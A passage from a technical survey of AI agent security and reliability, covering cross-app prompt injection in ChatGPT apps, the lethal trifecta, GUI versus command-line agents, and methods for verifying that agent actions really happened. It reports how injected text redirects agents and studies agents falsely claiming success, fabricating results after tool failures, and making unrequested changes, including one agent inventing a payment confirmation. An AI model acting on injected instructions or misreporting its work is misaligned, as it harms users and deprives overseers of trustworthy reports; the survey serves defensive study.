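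Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tested, though one model needed a differently worded message. The researchers ran several conversations for each model but didn't report success rates. The tests used the live platform, but with the researchers' own unpublished apps, so they don't show that a malicious app would get through OpenAI's review. The hotel app could only search. An app that makes bookings or sends messages could do more harm, but the model might also be more cautious about calling it.

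Removing the message function would not solve the problem, because instructions can enter the shared context in other ways. In further tests on GPT-5.5 Thinking, an instruction in a tool's description also influenced the model. Instructions in a tool's structured results reached the model too, but it did not follow any of the versions the researchers tried. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in the MSB benchmark.

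Wang and colleagues reported the function and its undocumented settings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. In May 2026, any connected app could still use the settings. OpenAI's classification makes some sense for the basic attack, since no one has fully solved prompt injection, but less sense for the undocumented settings. OpenAI could block third-party apps from using them without changing the model or breaking any documented feature.

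To address the larger problem, the researchers propose giving each app a separate context and controlling what passes between them. Prompt Flow Integrity, a related design described in a later section, keeps outside text away from the part of an agent with the most authority.

### How a hosted platform differs from a desktop

A malicious ChatGPT app can affect another app only through the model, because its code runs on the developer's server and in a sandboxed browser frame, where it cannot reach the user's files or other apps' accounts. A malicious MCP server that runs on a desktop without a sandbox can read other applications' files and stored logins directly. An outsider gains the same access once the planner runs their command, as happened in LayerX's test.

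The operator of a hosted platform can also protect users in ways that nobody can on a desktop. OpenAI reviews apps before it lists them, and because every message between apps passes through its systems, one change could protect all users at once. On a desktop, each user combines servers from different suppliers, and often nobody else knows which ones she uses.

The value of this central control depends on how the operator uses it. Wang and colleagues doubt that review would catch their attack, because some apps fetch the text of their messages from the developer's server while running, and the developer can change that text after approval. Hosting also doesn't protect the user's online accounts. Once she has connected an app, the model can call it in any of her conversations without her naming it. If one of those apps can send mail or delete files in online storage, a message from another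 app could lead the model to do so.

### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives users a test for recognising dangerous combinations of tools. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to combine all three, because the makers of the individual tools can't protect them from the combination.

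The agent in the meetings example has all three because it can read the budget file, read mail from outsiders, and send mail. These abilities can come from three different systems, as Errico and colleagues describe, or from one. Willison's example of a single system with all three is GitHub's MCP server, which could read problem reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

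Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but it is hard to block every way the agent can send data out. An agent that can load a web page or an image can put stolen data in the address it requests. If the user in the example stopped her agent from sending mail, the number of routes would fall from six to four, but the agent could still run a command that uploads the budget file to an attacker's server.

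The trifecta is a test for data theft, and attackers can do other kinds of harm without meeting all three of its conditions. An email can lead the planner to delete the budget notes if the agent takes in outside text and has the ability to delete. The agent doesn't have to read the notes or send any data off the computer. The program in LayerX's attack could have wiped the user's files without sending anything back. Wang and colleagues' attack sent a search to the wrong city without stealing any data. A user who removed every way of sending data out would still be exposed to attacks like these.

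A malicious tool can steal data even when only two of the three are present. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service, that secretly gave attackers a copy of every email it sent. The copying was built into the server's code, so the attackers didn't need hostile text to mislead the planner.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state (such as by deleting a file or running a program) or communicate externally. The agent in the meetings example has all three, so under this rule it should not work unsupervised.

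In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed the addition of changing state, but he later objected that the rule treats untrustworthy inputs plus the power to change state as a safe pair. He argues that this pair can do harm even without private data or sensitive systems. Meta's example of the pair is a research agent whose browser runs in a restrictive sandbox, without the user's logins, so it can damage little. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as a sensitive system. A personal computer surely counts if the agent can run commands on it under the user's account. An agent that can only post publicly under the user's name is harder to classify, but a stranger who controls its posts could still hurt the user's reputation.

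Counting properties session by session also misses text that an agent saved in an earlier session. An agent that reads no mail today seems to satisfy Meta's rule, even if its notes still contain a line from yesterday's hostile email. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro, quoted in The Decoder, uses a version of the rule that adds long-term storage as a fourth capability and allows an agent only two of the four at once.

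## What the agent does not know without a screen

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, because it lacks a fact that anyone looking at the screen would have. In Korgul and colleagues' calendar test, screenshots made no clear difference to how often planted text diverted the agent, but they could still help an agent tell which account is open, what question a dialog shows, or whether a button works.

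### What each interface reveals

A mail program's window shows much that the user never requested. The name of the open account is in one corner, a red banner appears when the mailbox is nearly full, and a grey "Send" button means that something is missing. An agent that sends mail by calling a function receives only what the function's developer chose to return, perhaps a message number and the word "sent".

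*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists coloured warnings, disabled buttons and layout among the signals that help an agent recover from errors, and argues that such recovery is impossible in a text-only environment. That claim is too strong, because an accessibility tree normally includes whether a button is active, and a good error message can explain a problem better than a grey button does. But the paper is right that the text has to include this information, and often it doesn't.

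The table gives the usual situation, though applications differ.

| State | On the screen | In a function's or command's reply | In the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes, if in view | Only if the developer included it | Usually the words, without the colour |
| Disabled control | Yes | Rarely, though the call may fail | Yes, if the control is in the tree |
| Open dialog | Yes | Rarely | Often, but perhaps not what it covers |
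| Default value | Often | Only if the reply repeats it | Often, if the field is in the tree |
| Selected account or document | Usually | Only if the tool includes it | Usually, if it has a label |
| Full text of a long field | Often cut off | Usually | Often |
| Record's identifier | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| Logs and background processes | Only if someone opens them | Yes, with the right command | Only if someone opens them |

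In some cases, text gives the agent more information than a screen would. The agent can use identifiers to tell apart two meetings with the same title, and error codes to tell a refused login from a lost connection. On Android phones, it can also use commands to retrieve battery history, notification logs and background processes, which *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes as state that never appears on any screen.

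Small errors are also easier to find in an application's data than in a picture of it. An agent might, for example, type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, and the result would look almost right in a screenshot. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic checks with human judgements of 120 completed desktop tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with the people on 113 tasks, while a language model that looked at screenshots and the record of actions agreed on 95.

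Some facts are easier to get from an image of the screen. A program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow and two boxes, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues left 17 generated tasks out of the benchmark because each had at least one requirement that code could not check reliably. Their results therefore cover tasks whose outcome software can read, and such tasks probably suit an agent without a screen.

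### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two ways of working on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including LibreOffice, Chrome, Zoom and the audio editor Audacity. Both kinds of agent had the same goal, starting state and final checks for each task. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired outcome, because the originals often included which menus to use. An agent passed a task only if it met every check.

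The visual agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents had to make their changes with CLI-Anything, a set of ready-made commands for each application. *CLI-Anything* (2026) describes these commands as a layer, above the real software, that agents can run and inspect. The command-line agents could also use the ordinary command line to look at files, but not to edit them. The researchers set these limits through instructions to the models, so the limits held only if the models followed the instructions.

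| Model | Screen only | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

The best visual agent beat the best command-line agent by 11 percentage points, although the command-line agent used a newer model. For the three models tested both ways, the gap was 24 to 35 points. The command-line agents' results also varied much more between kinds of work. GPT-5.5 passed every task in the game editor Godot but under 10% of those in RenderDoc, a tool for finding graphics faults. It took about three minutes per task, though, compared with nearly eight for the best visual agent.

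Most of the gap came from missing commands. Zhou and colleagues listed every checkpoint (each fact that the final checks could test) and had GPT-5.5 compare the list with the code behind the commands. A checkpoint counted as covered only if a command could reliably produce the final state that the check would read. Commands that worked in only a few cases, or that changed something without saving it to the file, did not count. The original commands covered 37.6% of checkpoints. The agent could still pass 48.2% of tasks, probably because the coverage figure weights all checkpoints equally, regardless of how many tasks use each one.

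The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands until they covered every checkpoint, and its pass rate on the same tasks rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Zhou and colleagues call the higher figure an upper bound because the repairs drew on knowledge of what the final checks would test. It estimates how well this agent could do if its commands left nothing out. A developer who writes commands for ordinary users doesn't have that knowledge and will miss some of what they need. The researchers did not test the repaired commands on new tasks.

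The figure is also not an upper limit for agents without a screen, since a better model might choose and combine the same commands more successfully. GPT-5.5 still failed 31% of the tasks with full coverage. In Chrome it passed 35% of tasks both before and after the repairs, while the best visual agent passed 88%. After the repairs it passed three fewer text document tasks and two fewer spreadsheet tasks, which could be chance.

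### Defaults and hidden settings

Missing commands usually cause an agent to fail or give up. It is worse for security when a command runs without an error but does something other than what the user meant. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

The term "implicit default reconstruction" refers to cases in which the agent must supply a value that the application's window would have filled in. In one task, the agent had to add a sphere to a drawing in the design program FreeCAD and label it "Planet". A person who clicks the sphere button gets an object with the internal name "Sphere" and then changes only the visible label. The command-line agent created an object with the internal name "Planet". Every check on the sphere failed because it looked for an object named "Sphere".

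That verdict is harsh, because the instruction never mentioned an internal name and the drawing may have looked right. But other files and scripts can refer to an object by its internal name, and they would not find this object. The agent had no way to tell that the choice mattered.

"Unobservable application semantics" means that the agent can't see how the application interprets a setting, so it guesses. One task in Audacity was to change the default sample format, which determines how precisely the program stores sound. The agent's commands did not cover this preference, and it treated a setting with a plausible name, DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice, as the target. Audacity kept the value in Quality/DefaultSampleFormat, which did not change. Audacity's preferences window would have given the agent a labelled menu. A similar mistake with a sharing or backup setting could leave a user wrongly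 believing she was protected.

The study doesn't show how common such guesses are. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of GPT-5.5's failures and attributed 94% of them to missing or faulty commands, but they included wrong guesses in that category if the relevant rule wasn't visible through the commands. Visual agents also made mistakes, mainly by carrying out steps wrongly or failing to find the right control.

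### Why other comparisons give a different ranking

OpenComputer, the source of most of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, includes a comparison with looser rules. Wei and colleagues removed the applications that do not suit a command line, leaving 343 tasks in 14 applications. Their command-line agent could use CLI-Anything, write its own Bash commands and Python scripts, and edit files directly.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the command-line agent passed 67.2% of the tasks and the visual agent 73.0%. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% with the screen. The gap for Sonnet 4.6 was 6 points, compared with 24 in Zhou and colleagues' test. The agent's ability to write scripts probably explains much of the difference, because it makes the agent less dependent on commands prepared in advance, though the selection of tasks will have helped too. The two studies share tasks and several authors, so their results are not fully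 independent.

Letting the agent write scripts makes it less secure, because it is no longer limited to what a fixed set of commands can do.

On phones, command-line agents completed more tasks than visual agents. Gu and colleagues gave the command-line agents the Android Debug Bridge, a tool developers use to control a phone from a computer, but no screenshots or accessibility tree. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 tasks, their best command-line agent completed 71.8%, compared with 69.3% for the best visual agent they ran themselves. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that more often involve several applications, the command-line agent completed 51.9% and the visual agent 43.2%.

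The command-line agents' lead was much larger on a suite of 45 task types that Gu and colleagues designed to favour the command line. The tasks included deleting every file of one kind, finding the three largest categories of expense, and working out whether anyone had sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. Command-line agents completed between 60.7% and 68.9% of the tasks, while visual agents completed between 22.2% and 33.3%. On tasks that spanned several applications, no visual agent completed more than about 11%. Gu and colleagues suggest that these agents have difficulty retaining what one application contained while processing a screenshot of another.

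The differences in these results could come from the model as well as the interface, because the visual agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while most of the command-line agents used leading commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7. The effect of the tasks is clearer, because the same two agents ranked differently on different sets of tasks. On AndroidWorld, a simple command-line agent with the model MiniMax M2.7 completed 57% of the tasks, while the visual agent GUI-Owl completed 69%. On the special suite, the command-line agent completed 67% and GUI-Owl completed 33%.

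The two interfaces may perform about equally well when they offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four tasks and let the same model operate it through either a window or functions. The results were within four points of each other, and the window did better in two tasks. The tasks were unusual, such as finding the way through a 3D scene and marking objects in a video, so the results provide little direct evidence about mail or files. But they support the view that the rankings mostly reflect which operations each interface offers and how well those suit the task.

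For a non-visual agent, an average pass rate is less useful than a list of what its tools don't cover. Gu and colleagues found no command-line solution for 13 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 16 of the 117 they used from MobileWorld. Some of these tasks needed a photograph or a drawing. A few depended on information shown only inside an application, such as the total of a shopping cart. An agent that could place the order but not read the total wouldn't know how much it was spending.

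The command-line agents got their knowledge through broad access to the applications' data. To compare text messages with meetings, an agent has to read both, and the debug bridge let it query the stored data directly. On a desktop, the same arrangement would give the planner more sources of outside text and more private data at once.

### Controls without names

An agent that reads the accessibility tree knows more about what is on the screen, provided the application's developers have named their controls. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how often developers do this in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Among images and controls that contain no text of their own, 57.3% had a description from the developer in the 2024 collection and 17.7% in the 2017 collection.

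The two figures don't prove that developers have improved by that much. The newer collection covers fewer applications, chosen because they suited recorded tasks, and uses a different method to capture screens. Both figures are also lower bounds on how well developers label meaningful images, because the tree doesn't distinguish these from decorations that need no description. For small tappable images, where a missing name is more clearly a defect, the 2024 figure is 62.8%.

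Text fields, switches, checkboxes and other input controls were the least likely to have descriptions, at 27.2% in the newer collection. Counting the grey hint text inside an empty field as a name raises this to only 31.0%. An agent can sometimes infer a field's purpose from text next to it in the tree. Without such a clue, it may put a private note in the field for customer messages, or turn on the switch that shares a folder instead of the one that backs it up.

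Tests may underestimate how often this happens. In the 2024 collection, about 70% of the pictures that people tapped while demonstrating a task on a phone had descriptions, compared with 61% of the other pictures on the same screens. In a benchmark built from such demonstrations, an agent mostly has to operate the better-labelled controls, but other tasks may depend on less well-labelled ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test any agents, so the effect on success rates is unknown.

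There is less systematic evidence for desktop computers, but developers of agents describe similar gaps:

- *Whole panels can be missing.* *ScaleCUA* (2025) found that several built-in macOS utilities, most notably System Settings, draw controls that do not appear in the accessibility tree at all. A user changes many of her privacy and security settings there.
- *Some applications draw their own contents.* Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, reports that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva paint most of their interface onto a single surface, so the browser has no separate elements to describe. Vardanyan runs a company that makes a browser agent.
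- *Layers can be unclear.* Vardanyan also found that if the tree does not record which element is on top, an agent may click a button behind an open dialog.
- *A listed action may do nothing.* *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent system developed mainly for macOS, mentions controls with a type but no name, out-of-date entries, and actions that do not reliably change anything.

A good tree is much shorter than the page it describes. In Vardanyan's example, a form field for a weight took more than 100 lines of web code and two entries in the tree. The agent loses nothing important there. But if the tree omits a warning, the planner cannot tell that the page had one.

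### Changes after the agent has looked

Even a complete description goes out of date. Suppose the planner in the meetings example reads that the supplier can talk at two o'clock. While it looks up the budget notes, the user uses her phone to accept another meeting at two. The planner still has the old calendar in its context. Unless it requests the calendar again, it will accept the supplier's offer and create a new clash.

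A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when a fact changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies how a hostile web page can exploit this delay in browser agents. The page can move a button so that the agent clicks something else, or leave the button in place but raise the price above the user's limit. The agent may also act on something that has expired, such as a one-time code.

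Agents that use screenshots have the same weakness. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) explains that a large model needs several seconds to interpret a screenshot, and the computer can't freeze everything else in the meantime. A function call that names a meeting by its identifier can't hit a different meeting when the layout changes, but it can still act on a meeting that has changed, unless the service compares versions and refuses the call. A person at the screen might also notice a new message pop up, whereas an agent that calls functions finds out only if it checks.

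### A correct message from the wrong account

Suppose the user in the meetings example has a work account and a private account in the same mail program. She switches to the private account to write to her daughter's school and doesn't switch back. Her agent's mail tool takes a recipient, a subject and body text, and sends the email from whichever account is active.

The planner writes a message accepting the supplier's offer and explaining that the budget review has to come first. The recipient, time and wording are correct, but the tool sends the message from the user's private account and returns "sent". The supplier now has her private address, and a remark about her employer's budget is in a mailbox that her employer doesn't control. Any answer from the supplier will go to the private account, which the agent might not check. The account's name was on the screen the whole time, but neither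 the planner's context nor the tool's output included it.

The agent can also write to the wrong file. A command that writes to "budget.txt" without naming a folder uses whichever folder the command line is working in. If the planner treats this as the new project's folder when it is last year's, the command may overwrite the wrong budget and still finish without an error.

Neither case involved an attacker, and a check that compared the message with the user's request would probably approve it, since she wanted that message. An attacker could also exploit such a gap without writing any instructions, for instance by putting a file with the expected name in a shared folder that the agent searches.

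None of these comparisons measured how often agents act in the wrong account or folder. Zhou and colleagues' example tasks mostly give the file's full path, and each task started from a prepared state with no user switching accounts in the background. A visual agent could make the same mistake by overlooking a small name in a corner of the screen, but the name would at least be visible to it.

This gap comes from the tool's design, and the developer can close it without adding a screen. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) builds agent interfaces with separate commands for reading an application's state. The planner could use such a command to check which account is active before it sends anything. The mail tool would be safer still if it required the account as an input and repeated it in the reply, because the user could switch accounts after the check but before the message is sent.

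## How to check that an action really happened

When a mail tool returns "sent", the planner's only evidence is that word. In the wrong-account example, the tool did send the message, but from an address the user would not have picked. To find out whether an action had the effect the user wanted, the agent program has to check the application afterwards.

### What "done" can mean

An agent that reports "I've moved the meeting" may be making up to four claims:

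- *The service accepted the call.* It received the request and did not refuse it.
- *The application changed.* The calendar now holds a different time for the meeting.
- *The change meets the user's goal.* The right meeting is at the right time, and the other attendees have notice of it.
- *Nothing else changed.* No other meeting moved, and nobody got a message the user didn't want them to get.

A service may accept a call and make the change several seconds later, or never. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) handles the delay by giving each action a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown. The "unknown" result matters when, for example, an agent reschedules a meeting and the check runs too early and still finds the old time. If the agent treated this as a failure, it might repeat the call and send every attendee a second notice.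 It can safely repeat the check, which only reads data.

An agent can also change an application without achieving the goal, for instance by moving the wrong one of two meetings with the same title. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent refunding a duplicate charge. The agent needs evidence that this particular charge is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the requested amount. Finding the same amount on another charge does not prove any of this. A check on a meeting should therefore use the event's identifier, not its title.

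Unwanted changes are the easiest to miss, because a check that looks only for the expected result will pass even if the agent also changed something else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 2,211 model-task combinations, all with harmless instructions. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. But *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined every request to change something in 5,825 runs and found that unrequested changes were rare.

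The difference may come from the tasks, since the benchmark with the higher rate includes traps that can lead an agent to do too much. The audit with the lower rate covered simple tasks on a single platform. It also examined only the agents' requests, not the platform's final state, so it would have missed any change the platform made by itself in response.

### Moving a meeting and checking the result

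Suppose the user in the meetings example now lets her agent change her calendar. She organised the supplier call herself, and she asks the agent to move it from ten o'clock to two and tell the other attendees, who are the supplier and a colleague from purchasing. The agent program can check the result in six steps:

1. *Record the prior state.* The program saves the event's identifier, time, time zone and attendees, along with the rest of her calendar and a list of the messages in her sent folder. It also notes which mail account is active.
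2. *State the expected result.* The event with that identifier should start at two and keep its length and attendees. Each of the two attendees should get one notice, from the work account. If the calendar service sends notices automatically, a separate email would be a duplicate. The program stores this description before the action, so that the planner can't later adjust it to fit the outcome.
3. *Act.* The planner makes one call that names the event's identifier.
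4. *Read back through a second channel.* A read-back is a fresh query of an application's state after an action. If an MCP server made the change, the program could query the calendar service directly, so that a fault in the server does not affect both the change and the check. It looks for the notices in the sent folder and watches for messages that bounce.
5. *Compare.* Ordinary code compares the event's fields and the notices with the expected result.
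6. *Look for unintended changes.* The program compares everything else it saved in the first step with the current state.

| What the program finds | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The same event at two, one notice per attendee, no other differences | The action worked as intended | Report success |
| The event still at ten | The change failed or is late | Read again before repeating the change |
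| Events at both ten and two | The tool copied the event | Remove the copy and check for extra notices |
| The event at two, but no notices | The agent did only half the task | Send the notices |
| Every weekly supplier call at two | The tool changed the whole series | Restore the old times and tell the user who got a notice |

Even a perfectly matching message in the sent folder shows only that the mail program sent it. It takes a reply or an acceptance to show that the supplier knows about the new time.

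Some benchmarks compare states in this way. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares an application's records before and after each task, and fails the agent for any addition, deletion or change that the task did not call for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with an expected version, field by field, in 507 business cases. This catches a duplicate support ticket, for example, even if the original is correct.

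Such comparisons are harder on a person's own computer. The benchmarks use isolated copies of applications, in which usually only the agent changes anything. In real use, new emails arrive and colleagues move meetings while the agent works. The program then has to work out which differences the agent caused, perhaps from the service's record of who made each change.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* points out that a test for unwanted changes must specify which objects and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. A request like "Move the supplier call to two and tell the attendees" provides nearly all of these details, but for one like "Sort out tomorrow's meetings", the planner or the user has to settle them before the agent acts.

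### How often agents claim success falsely

False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the application's state shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measured it in existing records from two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. AppWorld has tasks in personal applications such as email, calendar, payments and music, so it more closely matches the agent in the meetings example.

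| Setting | Failed runs counted | False successes | Share of those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | about 177 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | about 424 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 15 | 3% |
| tau2-bench, all three | 1,730 | 616 | 35.6% |
| AppWorld, two of four agent designs | 1,879 | 1,425 | 75.8% |

These figures are shares of failed runs only. The tau2-bench agents succeeded in 8,146 of 9,876 runs, so false success occurred in about 6% of all runs. If the agents also claimed success in every successful run, about 7% of their success claims were false.

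AppWorld's 75.8% has an even narrower denominator, which includes only failed runs in which the agent stated an outcome. An agent there can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and it wrote "success" in 1,425 of these 1,879 runs. The figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of success claims were false. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything, as well as two of the four agent designs, which always write "success" when they finish. The figure also comes from old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

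The models tested on tau2-bench were newer. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to produce reasons why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer there can check the state of the service independently, which could discourage false claims or expose them early. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and there was only one such setting, with 15 false successes.

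### Why a second model can miss a false claim

Developers often have a second model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, with five prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, and giving the judges the benchmark's specification of the task did not raise that score.

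Confident wording seems to have raised the judges' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent reported failure, regardless of the real outcome. The highest score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message hidden. It scored 0.58 with the message visible. But hiding the message slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's score, so the closing message can't be the whole explanation.

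Advani also reports that judges did poorly on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this is weak evidence of how well they detect false success. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 runs in which the agent admitted failure. The agent had failed in all 200, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

On tau2-bench, a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. It can help a company choose which conversations to inspect, but it can't confirm that an agent moved a particular meeting.

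Model judges can be more reliable when they answer narrow questions about recorded actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea on 12 routine tasks. Their judge answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about each task. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 99.3% of its answers in Singapore's tests and 95.6% in Korea's.

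In one of those runs, an agent sent a new employee a welcome email saying the staff handbook was attached, although it had noted earlier that it would not be able to attach the file. The judge checked the call that sent the email, found no attachment and marked the requirement as not met. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so the narrow questions may not explain all of the difference.

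In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker runs when the agent says it has finished. The checker receives only the user's original instruction and tools for inspecting the machine, so a confident closing message from the agent can't influence the check. It looks at the saved result, such as the calendar's stored data, and rejects evidence that exists only in a file the agent made for itself. If something is missing, the agent goes back to fix it, up to three times.

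### Requiring evidence in the agent's report

The easiest remedy is to make the agent state its evidence. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short tasks in which a tool had already failed, for instance because a web page had timed out or an attachment was missing. Six models each saw the request and the failed result, then wrote a report to the user. The researchers compared three sets of instructions. Each model wrote two reports per task under each set, and people scored all 3,600 reports.

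With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the agents' reports falsely claimed success. Adding an instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a fixed form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful reports rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the agents didn't avoid false claims just by refusing to help.

The 22.8% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For the three models tested first, nearly all the false claims came from tasks in which the user demanded one of a few fixed answers or asked the agent to hide the failure. Under ordinary instructions, the rate of false claims was 85% when the user demanded one of the fixed answers and close to zero on neutral requests.

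The tasks also contained no successful tool calls, so the study can't show whether the form would make an agent doubt actions that worked. Most tasks had a single step, and the models could see the failure in every case. Nothing checked the evidence field against an application. In the wrong-account example, the agent could fill in the form honestly, with "sent" as its evidence, and the user still wouldn't learn which address it used.

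### Requiring a measurement before the claim

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) tested a stricter rule in computer-aided design. Agents wrote code for mechanical parts from written specifications, and a program measured each finished part exactly. The paper counted a silent failure when an agent declared a valid part done although at least one measurement was wrong. Four models each attempted 13 tasks three times, for 156 attempts per method.

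Agents that wrote the code once and received no measurements declared 153 of the 156 parts done, and 22 were silent failures. In the other main test, the agents received measurements of each version and could revise it. The program accepted "done" only after the agent had seen measurements of its final code. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%.

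That comparison changed both the measurements and the rule about when an agent may claim success, so the researchers ran the same measurements without the rule. They got 14 silent failures, and only 68% of claims were correct. The rule seems to account for much of the improvement. However, the difference between 14 and 5 silent failures is only marginally significant, and the researchers tested two of the models without the rule three months after the matching tests with it. The evidence is stronger for the rise in correct claims.

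The rule makes the agent inspect the result, but the agent still has to compare that result with the request. In one of the five remaining failures, a hole measured 15 mm deep where the specification required 30 mm. The agent mentioned this in its final message but still declared the part done. A calendar check written in ordinary code would not accept a known mismatch.

Mechanical parts are also unusually easy to check, because a program can measure nearly everything in the specification and each attempt produces one object that nobody else is editing. The study did not test for side effects in other files or applications. One ambiguous specification accounted for many of the silent failures. With it excluded, 16 of 144 attempts without measurements failed silently, compared with 2 of 144 under the rule. Attempts with the extra checking used roughly 13 times as much input text.

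### Comparing answers with tool outputs

A third remedy is a monitor outside the agent. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment with real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They gave four agents 30 tasks, introduced faults such as timeouts, denied permissions and truncated data, and counted an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result. Fabrication in this sense overlaps with false success, but it concerns what the agent learned from its tools rather than whether the agent changed anything.

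One monitor combined a stronger model with ordinary code. After a visible error, the model could advise the agent on its next step. When the agent had an answer, the code checked whether the main values in it appeared in any tool output and recalculated simple totals. If the code found a problem, the agent could revise its answer once. In an early version, a model alone decided which answers to reject, and it rejected correct ones almost as often as wrong ones.

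In 2,100 runs with faults, the full monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. No error had appeared, and the agent had correctly added the rows it received.

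Instructing the agent never to invent values did not help with truncated data either, though it reduced fabrication across all faults to 13.7%. An agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed, so the check needs to compare the result with what a complete one would contain, for example by querying the database for the table's row count.

### How unnoticed errors add up

Suppose each step of a task has an independent 5% chance of going wrong unnoticed. The chance of at least one unnoticed error is then 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, over five steps and about 40% over ten. If a check after each step caught and corrected four out of five of these errors, the chance per step would fall to 1%, and the chance over five steps to about 5%.

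In practice, steps are seldom independent. If every error had the same cause, such as the wrong account being open throughout, the chance of at least one error in five steps would be 5%, but every step would be wrong in any run that had an error. An error in one step can also cause errors in the next.

Baek and colleagues describe a flight-booking task in which the agent clicked the "Pay" button. Its browser tool returned a suggestion to take a new snapshot of the page to see what had changed, but the agent only waited. It then told the user that it could see a message confirming the payment, although no tool had returned one. When it later took a snapshot, the browser still showed the payment form.

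The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and described a reservation page it had never observed. It then created two events in Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete. The calendar events existed, so a check of the calendar alone would have matched the agent's report, and a user who later saw them would have good reason to think she had a flight.

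Checking the payment before allowing the calendar step would have broken this chain. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch, which collects the lasting changes an action causes and compares them with what the application approved. It makes the changes final and lets dependent steps run only after this comparison. This can catch an approved database update that also produces an unapproved notification.

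In a test on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect change the researchers tried. It needs software that can hold changes back until after the comparison. A database can usually do this, but a mail program can't recall a delivered message. Before actions like this, the agent program has to check the recipient, account and text.

### Agents that can see also skip the check

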